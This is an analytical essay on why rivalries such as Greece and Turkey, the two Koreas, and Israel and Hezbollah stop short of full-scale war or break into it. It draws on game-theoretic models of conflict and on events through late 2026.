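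Hostility becomes weaker evidence of extremism as a conflict goes on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other group is extremist and a 5 per cent chance that people misread any friendly act. Someone who sees a hostile act at the beginning should put the chance of extremism at about 69 per cent. After twenty rounds, the chance of at least one misreading is 64 per cent, even between two friendly groups. Someone who sees hostility then, and doesn't know how it began, should put the chance of extremism at only about 15 per cent. These figures are also invented, and the calculation leaves out much of the model.

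The working-paper version, *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012), suggests that the mechanism could help explain cycles of ethnic conflict and international war. The mechanism seems most plausible where the two sides fight mainly because they fear each other. Greater trust would not by itself settle whether India or Pakistan should have Kashmir. Forgetting helps end conflict in the model because it leaves people uncertain about who was to blame. But governments keep records and teach children about past wars, often one-sidedly, so later generations may be surer than earlier ones that the other side started the fighting.

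### How well the models fit real wars

Fearon's 2004 model implies that a deal is hardest to reach in two kinds of civil war, those funded by contraband and "sons of the soil" wars, and both kinds do last unusually long. But Fearon had already found these patterns when he built the model, so they are weak evidence for it. He describes the commitment problem as a conjecture whose implications are consistent with the record.

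The model itself doesn't imply that contraband makes wars longer. In the worked example, a war lasts ten years on average with or without the extra income, and that income affects only whether the rebels can accept a deal. To explain longer wars, Fearon adds a reasonable assumption from outside the model, that unexpected events sometimes make a settlement possible during a war, but less often when the two sides are further apart.

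Some wars may also last a long time by chance, without any special cause. If every war had a one in ten chance of ending each year, about 12 per cent would last more than twenty years, even though they were no different from the rest. Fearon's data are close to this pattern, because the yearly chance of ending changes only slowly as a war gets older.

How wars end is more useful for telling the models apart. In the simplest commitment models, two sides that have started fighting continue until one wins or something from outside makes their promises credible. Fearon and Jin object that many wars end in negotiated settlements, which they think the ratchet effect explains better. Their objection is weaker against Powell's 2012 model, in which the sides can settle when power stops shifting quickly, and against Leventoğlu and Slantchev's, in which they can settle as resources run down.

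If leaders went to war because they were too optimistic and then learned from the fighting, they should adjust their demands after each major battle. But in a study of 22 decisions about whether to end six major wars, cited by Fearon and Jin, the political scientist Dan Reiter found that leaders often kept their demands unchanged after serious defeats, or even raised them. His explanations include the fear that a concession would look like weakness, which fits the ratchet effect, and the fear that the enemy wouldn't keep an agreement, which fits the commitment models. His evidence therefore counts against simple optimism but doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right. It also may not apply to guerrilla wars, because all six wars were between states.

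If both sides are too optimistic, a mediator can help by giving them a better assessment of the military situation. If they understand the situation well but can't trust each other, better information won't end the war, and they need someone to guarantee the settlement.

Most of these models also simplify war to two sides, each acting as a single decision-maker. Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* adds a third party that cares who wins, prefers to be on the winning side and may profit from the fighting while it lasts. Treating each side as a single decision-maker leaves out leaders who continue a war to save themselves. Fearon and Jin mention Hein Goemans's argument that Germany's leaders kept their war aims high in the First World War because they expected a revolution if they gained too little from it.

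*War and Conflict in Economics*, a review of the main economic models, concludes that laboratory and field studies often confirm the models' basic implications but also challenge the usual way of modelling conflict. Most of the models here allow only war or peace, which may be their most serious omission for the study of rivalry. Many rivals spend decades arming, making threats and occasionally shooting, while taking care to avoid full-scale war.

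## Greece and Turkey, and the two Koreas: hostility without full-scale war

Greece and Turkey have come close to war several times since 1974 without fighting one. North and South Korea have avoided full-scale war since 1953, although North Korea has killed several hundred South Koreans in that time. Neither pair has settled its dispute, and all four governments still prepare for war, though none seems to want it.

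### Cyprus and the Aegean

Cyprus has a Greek-speaking majority and a Turkish-speaking minority. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup there by Greek Cypriots who wanted union with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later, took more than a third of the island and has kept troops there since. The military government collapsed, and the civilians who replaced it decided against a war so far from the Greek mainland. The Turkish Cypriot state in the north now depends on Turkey much as Transnistria depends on Russia.

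In the Aegean, Greece and Turkey disagree about how much sea, seabed and air belongs to the Greek islands along the Turkish coast. Each claims six nautical miles of territorial sea there. Greece believes international law entitles it to twelve, which would raise its share of the Aegean from a little over 40 per cent to about 70. In 1995 the Turkish parliament authorized the government to respond by force if Greece extended its waters to twelve miles. Greece also claims ten miles of airspace, of which Turkey recognizes only six. Turkish pilots therefore fly through the outer four miles, and Greek pilots intercept them. A Greek and a Turkish jet collided in 2006, killing the Greek pilot.

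The seabed dispute between Greece and Turkey is about whether small islands carry the same seabed rights as a mainland. When Greece objected to a seismic survey in October 2020, the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2020) put the survey area 15 kilometres from Turkey and 425 kilometres from the Greek mainland. This comparison leaves out Kastellorizo, a Greek island about two kilometres off the Turkish coast. If Kastellorizo carries the same seabed rights as other land, Greece has a strong claim to much of the area.

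The International Court of Justice could draw the maritime boundary, but Greece would ask it to rule only on the seabed and the waters above it, while Turkey wants to negotiate all their disputes together. Either government would also find it hard to survive an unfavourable ruling. Both can put off a decision because the dispute does little damage in most years, as in the other rivalries of this kind that Cox describes.

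### The crises of 1987, 1996 and 2020

In 1976 Greece and Turkey agreed in Bern to avoid steps on the Aegean seabed that might upset their talks. In March 1987 each accused the other of breaking that agreement. Greece was taking control of an oil company that planned to drill near the island of Thasos, and Turkey announced that a survey ship would enter disputed waters with a naval escort. Greek prime minister Andreas Papandreou put the armed forces on alert to stop the ship. He also suspended the work of an American base and sent his foreign minister to Bulgaria, a member of the Warsaw Pact, which made the crisis a problem for the Western alliance. Turkish prime minister Turgut Özal then announced that the ship would stay in Turkish waters as long as Greece did not drill in disputed ones, and the crisis ended.

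The crisis of January 1996 was over two uninhabited islets, called Imia in Greek and Kardak in Turkish. A Turkish freighter had run aground there, and its captain had refused help from a Greek tug because he thought he was in Turkish waters. When the story reached the press, the mayor of a nearby Greek island raised a flag on one of the islets. Turkish journalists flew in by helicopter and replaced it with a Turkish one, Greek sailors changed it back, and within days both navies had gathered. Turkish commandos then landed on the second islet at night, and a Greek helicopter crashed during a reconnaissance flight, killing its crew of three. President Bill Clinton and his envoy Richard Holbrooke telephoned both capitals and got both sides to withdraw, on terms that the Greek newspaper Proto Thema gives as "no ships – no troops – no flags".

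In August 2020 Turkey sent the survey ship *Oruç Reis*, again with an escort, into waters that Greece claims. The Greek frigate *Limnos* and a Turkish frigate collided, apparently by accident and with little damage. This time Germany did most of the mediating. NATO set up a hotline between the two militaries at the start of October, but the *Oruç Reis* resumed its survey less than two weeks later. Turkey withdrew it only at the end of November.

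None of these crises ended by settling who owned the disputed areas, so the same quarrels could come back. Özal's offer and Clinton's formula both returned the two sides to roughly where they had been a week earlier, and neither had to present the outcome as a defeat. On the thirtieth anniversary of the Imia crisis, the Greek prime minister was still denying that there were any "grey zones" in the Aegean.

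### What NATO and Washington contributed

Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952, and shared membership is the usual explanation for why they have not fought. American pressure has helped at times. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey that if it invaded Cyprus, NATO might not protect it from the Soviet Union, and Turkey called off the invasion. But the United States failed to prevent Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, when Greece and Turkey had been allies for 22 years.

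The political scientist Ronald Krebs argued in 1999 that NATO had made the rivalry between Greece and Turkey worse. The alliance protected both states from the Soviet Union, leaving them freer to focus on each other, and its members supplied them with modern weapons. This is plausible for the 1960s and 1970s, but it is hard to know what the two would have done without a common ally to turn to in the 1996 crisis. The alliance probably did little to reduce the number of crises but did more to help end them.

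NATO also does not clearly oblige its members to defend one ally against another. Greece tried to fill this gap by signing a defence pact with France in 2021.

### Have Greece and Turkey been in an arms race?

Researchers usually test for an arms race with a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who studied war. For Greece, it would be

yearly change in Greek spending = *k* × Turkish spending − *a* × Greek spending + *g*.

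Here *k* measures how strongly Greece reacts to Turkey's spending, *a* how far the burden of existing forces holds Greek spending back, and *g* any grievance that would make Greece arm regardless. Turkey has an equation of the same form. If *k* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3 for both states, spending eventually levels off, but if the two values are reversed, it grows without limit. The statistical question is whether *k* is above zero, which would mean that one state's spending helps predict the other's later spending.

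Researchers disagree about whether Greece and Turkey have engaged in an arms race. Christos Kollias and Stelios Makrydakis concluded in 1997 that the two countries were systematically competing in armaments. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith later found little sign of a Richardson-style race between Greece and Turkey, although they did find one between India and Pakistan. In a 2002 review, Jurgen Brauer found that the results varied a good deal with the model and data used.

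Spending can also move together for other reasons. For years the US Congress kept military aid at about seven dollars for Greece to every ten for Turkey, so a rise in one country's aid meant a rise in the other's, even if neither was reacting to the other. Spending can also diverge while hostility continues. Greece cut its military spending by roughly two-fifths during its debt crisis after 2009, but Turkey did not follow, perhaps because it also faced Kurdish insurgents and a war in Syria.

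Greece and Turkey's purchases of particular weapons seem more closely linked than their military budgets, perhaps because most of the budget money pays for salaries and pensions. In January 2024 the United States approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey and F-35 fighters to Greece on the same day, largely because selling to only one would have caused trouble with the other. The two states probably choose ships and aircraft with each other in mind, but there is no good evidence that their budgets drive each other up.

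### From the earthquakes to the Athens Declaration

In February 1999 Turkish agents captured the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Öcalan in Kenya, where the Greek ambassador had been hiding him. The episode humiliated Greece, and the Greek foreign minister lost his job. Relations between Greece and Turkey began to thaw that summer, when their foreign ministers opened talks. Large earthquakes then struck Turkey in August and Athens three weeks later. They made the thaw popular, as each country sent rescuers to the other and public opinion became noticeably warmer. That December Greece stopped blocking Turkey's candidacy for the European Union.

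After several years of threats, relations thawed a second time following the much larger earthquake of February 2023. That December the two governments signed the Athens Declaration on friendly relations, which is not legally binding and leaves the boundaries to be settled later. They still dispute territorial waters, the seabed, offshore energy and airspace (Xinhua, *Turkish president calls for Aegean stability in talks with Greek counterpart*, 2026).

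Encounters at sea have continued, now mostly around ships surveying for or laying undersea cables. In July 2024 both navies sent ships to the waters where an Italian vessel was surveying the route of a power cable from Crete to Cyprus. Gerapetritis (2024), in *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs George Gerapetritis in the “Parapolitika” newspaper*, insisted that there had never been a risk of a "hot incident". He was under attack at home for weakness and had reason to play down the danger, but the Cyprus Mail's *Interconnector research vessel monitored by Turkish navy* (2024) reports that diplomats resolved the matter. When the same vessel went out again in August, a Turkish frigate stayed about 25 nautical miles away.

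In May 2026 a Turkish naval vessel told a ship laying cable between two Greek islands that it was in an area under Turkish jurisdiction. A Greek frigate rejected this claim, and the Turkish vessel left, according to SigmaLive's *Turkish torpedo boat harasses Greek vessel off Kos*. Greek Reporter's *Turkish Warship Harasses Cable-laying Vessel in the Aegean* (2026) says such incidents have become more frequent since early 2026, when Turkey stepped up its claim that all maritime activity east of the 25th meridian, roughly the middle of the Aegean, needs its permission. Both accounts come from the Greek side of the dispute.

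The cable from Crete to Cyprus led to another confrontation in November 2026. Greece announced that a French ship would resume the survey, and Turkey called the plan unlawful, saying that part of the area lay on its continental shelf, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye, Greece at odds over maritime notices*. Turkish and French officials then negotiated the wording and coordinates of a Turkish notice to shipping. The ship began work on 12 November with two frigates nearby, a Turkish one and the Greek *Limnos*, which had been in the 2020 collision.

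Hürriyet Daily News' *French vessel launches eastern Mediterranean surveys for cable project* reports that the French vessel's cable survey went ahead because Turkey had authorized it. iefimerida.gr's *Σε διεθνή ύδατα το Abeille Marengo* (2026) reports that the Turkish frigate sent a mild radio message that did not mention authorization. Each public could therefore believe that its own government had conceded nothing. The arrangement worked because it was vague, and a clear statement of who had given permission would probably have stopped the ship.

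This vagueness may become harder to maintain. *Μετά το «γκρι καλώδιο», έρχεται η «Γαλάζια Πατρίδα»* (Μακρυγιάννης, 2026) reports that Ankara is preparing to write its maritime claims into law. A later Turkish government could then appear to break its own law whenever it let such a survey pass. *Νέα πρόκληση από Τουρκία* (Katsaros, 2026) reports that Turkey has also reserved an area south of Kastellorizo for one of its own survey ships until 12 December.

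Even so, the two governments are talking. Their intelligence chiefs met secretly in Athens in late August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish, Greek spy chiefs discuss Aegean tension in rare meeting*. On 28 November President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told Greece's president, whose role is largely ceremonial, that Turkey wanted a peaceful and prosperous Aegean.

### The Korean armistice and the attacks of 1968 and 2010

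The Korean dispute began as a contest over which of two governments should rule the whole peninsula. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and the United States and then China intervened. The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting, but no peace treaty followed. The armistice set up the Military Demarcation Line and, around it, a demilitarized zone four kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long. American troops stayed in the South under a defence treaty, and the North later signed one with China.

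The worst violence since then came in the late 1960s, when clashes along the border killed around 300 South Korean and more than 40 American soldiers. On 21 January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos got within a few hundred metres of the presidential residence in Seoul, where they meant to kill President Park Chung Hee. Two days later North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, and held its crew for eleven months. Park wanted to retaliate. But the United States had half a million soldiers in Vietnam and did not want a second war, so President Johnson sent an envoy to talk Park out of it and offered South Korea another $100 million in military aid.

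North Korean agents tried to kill Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, in Myanmar in 1983 and bombed a South Korean airliner in 1987. Neither attack led to war, although the first killed seven senior officials and the second killed 115 people, according to *Inter-Korean Relations*, a history by NCNK, an American organization that specializes in North Korea.

In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries blamed a North Korean torpedo, but Pyongyang denied responsibility. That November North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians, and South Korean artillery fired back. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, later wrote that Seoul's original plans for retaliation had also involved aircraft, and that American officials spent days persuading it to do less.

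In both 1968 and 2010, the alliance with the United States limited South Korea's response to North Korean attacks. The alliance also protects South Korea from invasion, which makes it easier for Seoul to leave an attack partly unanswered. A South Korean government that had to rely on its own reputation for toughness might have retaliated much harder. But North Korea may have learned from this restraint that it could kill South Koreans and face little retaliation.

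South Korean leaders also have to think about Seoul, which lies about 40 kilometres from the border in a region that holds half the country's population. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2020 that North Korea had nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of major South Korean population centres, and that these could kill more than 10,000 people in an hour. When the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, its planners expected hundreds of thousands of casualties if the North responded with full-scale war.

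### The stability-instability paradox

Some attacks may happen because full-scale war is so unlikely. This idea, called the stability-instability paradox, goes back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1965 and is often applied to India and Pakistan.

The argument depends on how much the weapons reduce the chance of escalation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small attack is worth 5 to the attacker. Without nuclear weapons, it has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a war in which the attacker would lose 100. The expected loss is 10, so the attacker holds back. With nuclear weapons, the attacker would lose 10,000 in a war. If the defender is so cautious that the chance of escalation falls to 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is only 1, and the attack looks worthwhile. If the chance falls only to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is still 10, and the attacker holds back. Nuclear weapons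 can therefore encourage small attacks or discourage them, and the theory alone is not enough to predict which.

Scholars also disagree about why a weaker state would feel safe attacking. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that Pakistan was relying on the danger of escalation in Kashmir. In his view, a small attack could deter India from a large response and draw in outside mediators only because nuclear war seemed possible. Making escalation less likely would invite more attacks on Snyder's account, but would remove some of the reason for them on Kapur's.

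### Testing the paradox on Korea

If nuclear weapons made North Korea bolder, its attacks should have worsened as its arsenal grew. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and had about 50 warheads by 2025, according to SIPRI.

| Period | North Korea's nuclear weapons | Main attacks and clashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1990 | None | Border fighting and the raid on Seoul in the late 1960s; bombings in 1983 and 1987 |
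| 1991–2005 | In development | Submarine landing in 1996; naval battles in 1999 and 2002 |
| 2006–2012 | First tests, few weapons | *Cheonan* and Yeonpyeong in 2010, with 50 deaths |
| 2013–2026 | Growing arsenal | Mines injured two soldiers in 2015 and three in 2026; soldiers shot a South Korean official at sea in 2020 |

Most of the killing between the two Koreas took place before North Korea had nuclear weapons, and there has been very little since its arsenal became large. This is closer to the opposite of what the stability-instability paradox predicts. The attacks of 2010 fit the paradox better, since they came four years after North Korea's first nuclear test, but the two navies had already fought in the same waters in 1999 and 2002.

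A broader version of the paradox is a better explanation. North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery long before its first nuclear test in 2006, and the United States could destroy North Korea, so both sides already had good reason to avoid a total war. This may have made smaller attacks seem safe, but it does not explain why they became rarer. After the shelling of Yeonpyeong, South Korea promised a stronger response to future attacks, and the North may also have found that missile tests attract attention at less risk.

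Studies of many states disagree too. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs to fight a war, but more likely to have lesser clashes, as the paradox implies. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that this earlier work implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Statistical models tend to produce such numbers when the data contain hardly any cases of one kind, so the figure reflects the method more than the effect of the weapons. Using what they considered better methods, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, either in wars or in smaller conflicts.

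That result does not show that the weapons have no effect. Nine nuclear-armed states form only 36 pairs, and most of those, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fight, so even a fairly large effect could go undetected. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, which describes the Koreas if the United States is left out. But they attributed this to nuclear states taking on wider interests, which does not seem to fit North Korea well. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley found in 2007 that international crises tended to be less violent when more of the participants had nuclear weapons. Overall, there is moderately good evidence for the first half of the paradox, that nuclear rivals avoid total war, but only weak evidence that they fight more small conflicts as a result.

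### Why a recognized line matters

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and war, argued that limits on force hold best when they are conspicuous, so both sides can tell at once when someone has crossed one. The Korean armistice set a line on land but none at sea. The UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, drew a sea boundary on its own in 1953, and North Korea rejects it. The naval battles of 1999 and 2002 and both attacks in 2010 took place near that boundary. The land border has been much quieter since the 1960s.

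The comparison is suggestive, though fishing boats and patrols meet at sea, while a four-kilometre buffer separates soldiers on land. An agreed line is not essential either, since few people have died in the Aegean, where Greece and Turkey have hardly any agreed boundaries. The two countries seem to rely more on restraint, such as Greece keeping to six miles of territorial sea and both leaving disputed oil in the ground.

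The line dividing the Koreas on land is now also in dispute. Many of the markers placed in 1953 have disappeared. SpaceWar reported that in November 2025 a South Korean military official blamed the missing markers for repeated crossings by North Korean soldiers who were building roads and fences and laying mines. Seoul proposed talks on where the line runs. A year later, a retired South Korean general who had negotiated with the North said the two sides no longer recognized a common line, according to Park (2026), in *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*.

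On 21 September 2026 North Korean mines injured three South Korean soldiers, and Pyongyang denied responsibility. The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) places the explosion inside the demilitarized zone in one sentence and south of it in another. The location matters because the UN Command, which oversees the armistice in the South, treats fences and mines north of the demarcation line as legitimate but mines south of the line as an "automatic violation", according to DW.

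North Korean soldiers then crossed the line about 30 times in October and 10 times in November, according to military data that an opposition lawmaker released. They had crossed some 20 times in August and 30 in September. The military had counted 16 crossings from March to mid-December 2025, ten of them in November, according to Lokmat Times (2025). The number has clearly risen, although the latest monthly figure is no higher than a year earlier. The count also depends on whose map of the line one uses.

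The crossings look more like construction work than raids. South Korean troops respond with broadcasts and then warning shots. Yang reports in *Unusual North Korean Military Demarcation Line Infringement* that this made 20 to 30 North Korean soldiers turn back in an earlier case, in June 2024. The procedure gives both sides several chances to stop before anyone aims at a person, but it works less well if the soldiers believe they are on their own side of the line.

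### Two states, hostile or peaceful

In December 2023 Kim Jong Un declared that the two Koreas were hostile states at war and gave up unification as a goal. North Korea has since demolished monuments to unification, cut road and rail links and removed unification from its constitution. *Peace First* (Choi, 2026) describes dormant military hotlines and two armies with no working mechanism for managing a crisis.

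Some indirect communication remains. Between September 2025 and January 2026, six South Koreans, including an intelligence employee and two army officers, allegedly flew drones into the North four times. President Lee Jae Myung expressed regret in April, and Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, responded favourably the same day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026*. These public statements were enough to contain the incident, but they would be a slow way to stop an exchange of artillery fire.

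The tone had worsened by autumn. On 19 October Kim Yo Jong accused Seoul of raising tension along the demarcation line. Experts cited by Jung (2026), in *N. Korea seeks to cement permanent border as Seoul vows firm response*, thought the North wanted to make the line a permanent border between two states. After North Korea launched missiles at the end of the month, Seoul was still asking for military talks and had received no answer, according to Euronews' *North Korea warns South Korea with ballistic missiles* (2026).

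Lee's government has responded with its own two-state policy. It would treat the North as a state, respect its political system, and renounce hostile acts and unification by absorption, while keeping peaceful unification as a distant aim. It no longer insists on nuclear disarmament as the first step and would begin with a freeze (The Straits Times, *South Korea shifting to ‘peace first’ North Korea policy, retains denuclearisation goal*, 2026).

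The policy addresses what may be the North's greatest fear, that a richer and more populous South will take it over as West Germany took over the East. But Seoul cannot easily make a credible commitment to it. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, the constitution still calls for unification, and Lee's conservative predecessor tried to change the North through pressure and outside information. Pyongyang also cites the South's joint exercises with the United States and its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine as proof that nothing has changed, according to 38 North's *Recognizing Separation, Creating Peace* (2025).

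The United States has partly removed one of these grievances. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump ordered fewer joint exercises in August 2026, and that the allies cancelled the second half of the one under way. The crossings rose the following month. The concession did not necessarily cause the increase, but it clearly did not make the border calmer.

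Conservatives in Seoul object to the policy on other grounds. Park (2026) reports in *Experts warn 2-state approach could make Korean division permanent* that Thae Yong-ho, a former North Korean diplomat who defected in 2016, warned against believing that recognition will guarantee peace. Others at the same forum feared that recognition would make division permanent. That would be a real loss to divided families and to anyone who hopes for change in the North, but a permanent border could still help prevent war if the two sides can agree where it is.

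### The pairs that are missing

Greece and Turkey have gone 52 years without a full-scale war, and the Koreas 73. The two pairs have features in common, such as a powerful ally in Washington and crises that ended with a return to the previous position, but comparing them can't show that these features keep the peace. Both pairs are in the comparison because their restraint held, and it leaves out pairs that had similar restraints and went to war anyway.

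After the fighting of 2014 and early 2015, Russia and Ukraine had a ceasefire line in eastern Ukraine, international monitors along it, and mediation by France and Germany. For seven years the violence stayed well below what Russia was capable of, but in February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Armenia and Azerbaijan kept most of their clashes small from 1994 until they went to war in 2020, so an observer in 2019 could have listed them as another case of successful containment.

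The records of the two Koreas since 1953 and Greece and Turkey since 1974 do not show that the risk of full-scale war is low. Together the pairs have gone 125 years without one. If the risk had been 2.4 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no war in that time, so the usual statistical test could not quite rule out a risk that high. At that rate, the chance of war over fifty years would be about 70 per cent. The calculation also overstates the evidence for a low risk, because it treats the pairs as if they had been chosen in 1953 and 1974, before anyone knew that they would avoid full-scale war.

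## Israel and Hezbollah: limited violence and its breakdowns

Israel and Hezbollah have fought two wars since the summer of 2023. Before then, they had gone 17 years without one and seemed to be another success for restraint, although they had no agreed border and regularly threatened to devastate each other. Libnanews' *Liban : 4 390 morts depuis mars, selon la Santé* (2026) reports the Lebanese Health Ministry's count of 8,957 people killed in Lebanon from October 2023 to 5 November 2026, 4,390 of them since 2 March 2026. The ministry does not say how many were fighters.

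Hezbollah is a Shia Muslim movement that formed with Iranian help after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. It holds seats in Lebanon's parliament, runs schools and hospitals, and for years had a stronger army than the Lebanese state. It rejects Israel's right to exist, and Israel and the United States regard it as a terrorist organization.

| Period | Main restraint | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2000 | Both sides mostly spared civilians | Israel withdrew from Lebanon |
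| 2000–2006 | Hezbollah attacked mainly in one small disputed area | Hezbollah's raid of July 2006 and Israel's response |
| 2006–2023 | Very little fire across the border | Hezbollah opened fire the day after Hamas attacked Israel |
| October 2023–September 2024 | Most attacks stayed near the border | Israel escalated to full-scale war |
| November 2024–March 2026 | Hezbollah held its fire, but Israel kept striking | The war with Iran spread to Lebanon |
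| Since June 2026 | Fewer attacks, under a ceasefire that each side accuses the other of breaking | Still in force in November 2026, despite Israeli strikes |

### Rules about civilians

From 1985 Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon that it called a security zone, and Hezbollah fought to drive it out. Both sides treated soldiers and fighters there as fair targets. After a week of heavy fighting in July 1993, they reached an unwritten understanding about civilians. Hezbollah would not fire rockets into northern Israel as long as Israel did not attack Lebanese villages. Each side enforced this itself; if Israeli fire killed villagers, for example, Hezbollah fired at Israeli towns.

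The arrangement collapsed in April 1996. Israel bombed Lebanon for 16 days, and its artillery killed more than 100 civilians who were sheltering at a United Nations base in Qana. The United States and France then brokered an unsigned written understanding. It prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of populated areas to launch attacks, but left both sides a right of self-defence. A committee of American, French, Syrian, Lebanese and Israeli officials heard complaints. It could not punish anyone, but a side that thought the other had broken the rules could now bring a complaint instead of retaliating immediately.

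The rules also favored Hezbollah. They restricted Israel's use of air power against Lebanese towns and left Hezbollah free to fight a guerrilla war in the security zone, where it killed about two dozen Israeli soldiers in a typical year. These losses gradually turned the Israeli public against staying.

Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000. *The Second Lebanon War* (Dekel, 2017) reports that it coordinated the withdrawal with the UN and not with the Lebanese government. UN surveyors marked the Blue Line to confirm that Israel had left, but a permanent border would have required both states' agreement. *New Rules of the Game* (Sobelman, 2004) found that the line became much quieter than many Israeli officials had predicted. Hezbollah mostly attacked Israeli posts in the Shebaa Farms, an uninhabited area of about 25 square kilometres that Israel had captured from Syria in 1967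 and that Hezbollah says is Lebanese.

### The 2006 war

On 12 July 2006, Hezbollah fighters crossed the Blue Line, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two others, hoping to exchange them for prisoners. Hezbollah had captured soldiers in the Shebaa Farms in 2000 without starting a war, but this time Israel responded with 34 days of bombing and a ground invasion. Neither side won the war, which killed about 1,100 people in Lebanon, most of them civilians, and about 160 Israelis. The UN Security Council called for southern Lebanon to be free of armed groups, but Hezbollah remained there.

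Soon afterwards, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told an interviewer that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to war. Many Israelis took this as proof that the war had deterred him. Henkin (2014), in *And What If We Did Not Deter Hizbollah?*, points out that Nasrallah was speaking to a Christian television station, whose audience he wanted to reassure. In the same interview he said that Israel would have attacked within months anyway. He may not have been sincere, but if he did not expect a war, it began partly because the limits were tacit and he had to guess from past cases how much Israel would tolerate.

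### How the two sides communicated limits

Sobelman (2017), in *Learning to Deter*, compares the years before and after the 2006 war and argues that Israel and Hezbollah learned from it to tell each other carefully what they could do and what would make them do it, which contributed to a decade without war. He adds that a weaker side can deter a stronger one if it reduces its own vulnerability and increases its opponent's.

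Many of the threats were public and specific. In 2008 an Israeli general, Gadi Eisenkot, warned that Israel would treat any village used to fire on it as it had treated Dahiya, a Beirut suburb it had largely flattened in 2006. Nasrallah replied in 2010 that Hezbollah would hit Tel Aviv if Israel hit Dahiya, and would bomb Tel Aviv's airport if Israel bombed Beirut's. Valensi and Schweitzer, who studied his speeches in *Hezbollah's Concept of Deterrence vis-à-vis Israel according to Nasrallah* (2017), concluded that he described Hezbollah's weapons in order to prevent a war.

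Threats work better if the other side also believes that holding back will keep it safe. In June 2016 Israel's defence minister said during a visit to the border that Israel's only plan there was to maintain the quiet. A week later the head of military intelligence said neither side would object to another quiet decade (Sobelman 2016, *Deterrence Has Kept Hezbollah and Israel At Bay*).

Other rules concerned places and targets. Israel bombed Hezbollah's weapons shipments in Syria many times but almost never struck in Lebanon. Hezbollah usually answered the killing of its members with a single attack on Israeli soldiers. In January 2015 an Israeli strike in Syria killed six Hezbollah members and an Iranian general. Ten days later Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers near the Shebaa Farms. It told Israel through UN peacekeepers that it did not want to escalate, and Israel took no further action.

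By matching an attack, a side can show that it considers the exchange finished. In August 2021, Israeli aircraft bombed open ground in Lebanon after rocket fire, and Hezbollah fired 19 rockets at open ground in return. In September 2019, Hezbollah fired missiles at an Israeli army vehicle and hit nobody. The Israeli army flew unhurt soldiers to hospital in bandages, apparently so that Hezbollah would believe it had taken its revenge. The deception let both sides stop without losing face.

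Hezbollah also used threats to gain concessions. In 2022 it threatened Israel's development of an offshore gas field while Israel and Lebanon were negotiating a maritime boundary. Israel delayed work on the field, gave up another disputed area and signed a deal that autumn, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Does Hezbollah Wield Coercive Power over Israel?* That piece summarizes Sobelman's argument that the threats worked. The Israeli government of the time presented the deal as an achievement that secured its gas supply.

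### Was it deterrence?

Henkin doubts that the 2006 war explains the quiet. Hezbollah also has to think about Lebanese politics. After Israel withdrew in 2000, many Lebanese saw no further need for a private army, and Henkin argues that occasional clashes helped Hezbollah justify its weapons. Hezbollah had also disowned other groups' rocket attacks in 2003, before the war, but Israelis took such a denial as a sign of deterrence only in 2007. The damage from the war did not turn most Shia against Hezbollah either. Their support for it was generally above 85 per cent over the next four years.

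From about 2012, Hezbollah also had thousands of fighters in Syria's civil war, which gave it good reason to avoid a second front. This could explain much of the quiet even if Hezbollah had not feared Israel.

But the domestic explanation overlaps with deterrence. Other Lebanese opposed a war with Israel partly because they expected Israel to destroy much of the country, as Israeli generals had repeatedly threatened. The matched responses of 2015 and 2021 are also difficult to explain unless Hezbollah cared how Israel would react. Deterrence probably limited the size of Hezbollah's attacks, but it is much harder to say how many attacks the group would have launched without it.

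In August 2023, two months before Hezbollah opened fire, Schweitzer, Mizrahi and Shapira described the balance of deterrence as central to Hezbollah's strategy, but warned that Nasrallah's taste for risk and changes in the region could still lead to war.

### From controlled exchanges to war

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. The next day Hezbollah fired on Israeli positions in the Shebaa Farms, in what it called support for Gaza. Anadolu's *ODAK*, a Turkish chronology of the conflict, describes the next eleven months as "controlled tension". Most attacks fell within a few kilometres of the border, and most of the dead were fighters or soldiers. But the exchanges killed about 600 people in Lebanon and 50 on the Israeli side, and emptied towns on both sides of the border.

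In late July 2024 a rocket killed twelve children and teenagers in the Golan Heights. Israel blamed Hezbollah, which denied firing it, and killed Fuad Shukr, a senior Hezbollah commander, in Beirut. Hezbollah waited almost four weeks before retaliating. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Nasrallah then signalled that Hezbollah had finished retaliating and wanted to return to the previous limits, while telling his supporters that the attack had been a great success.

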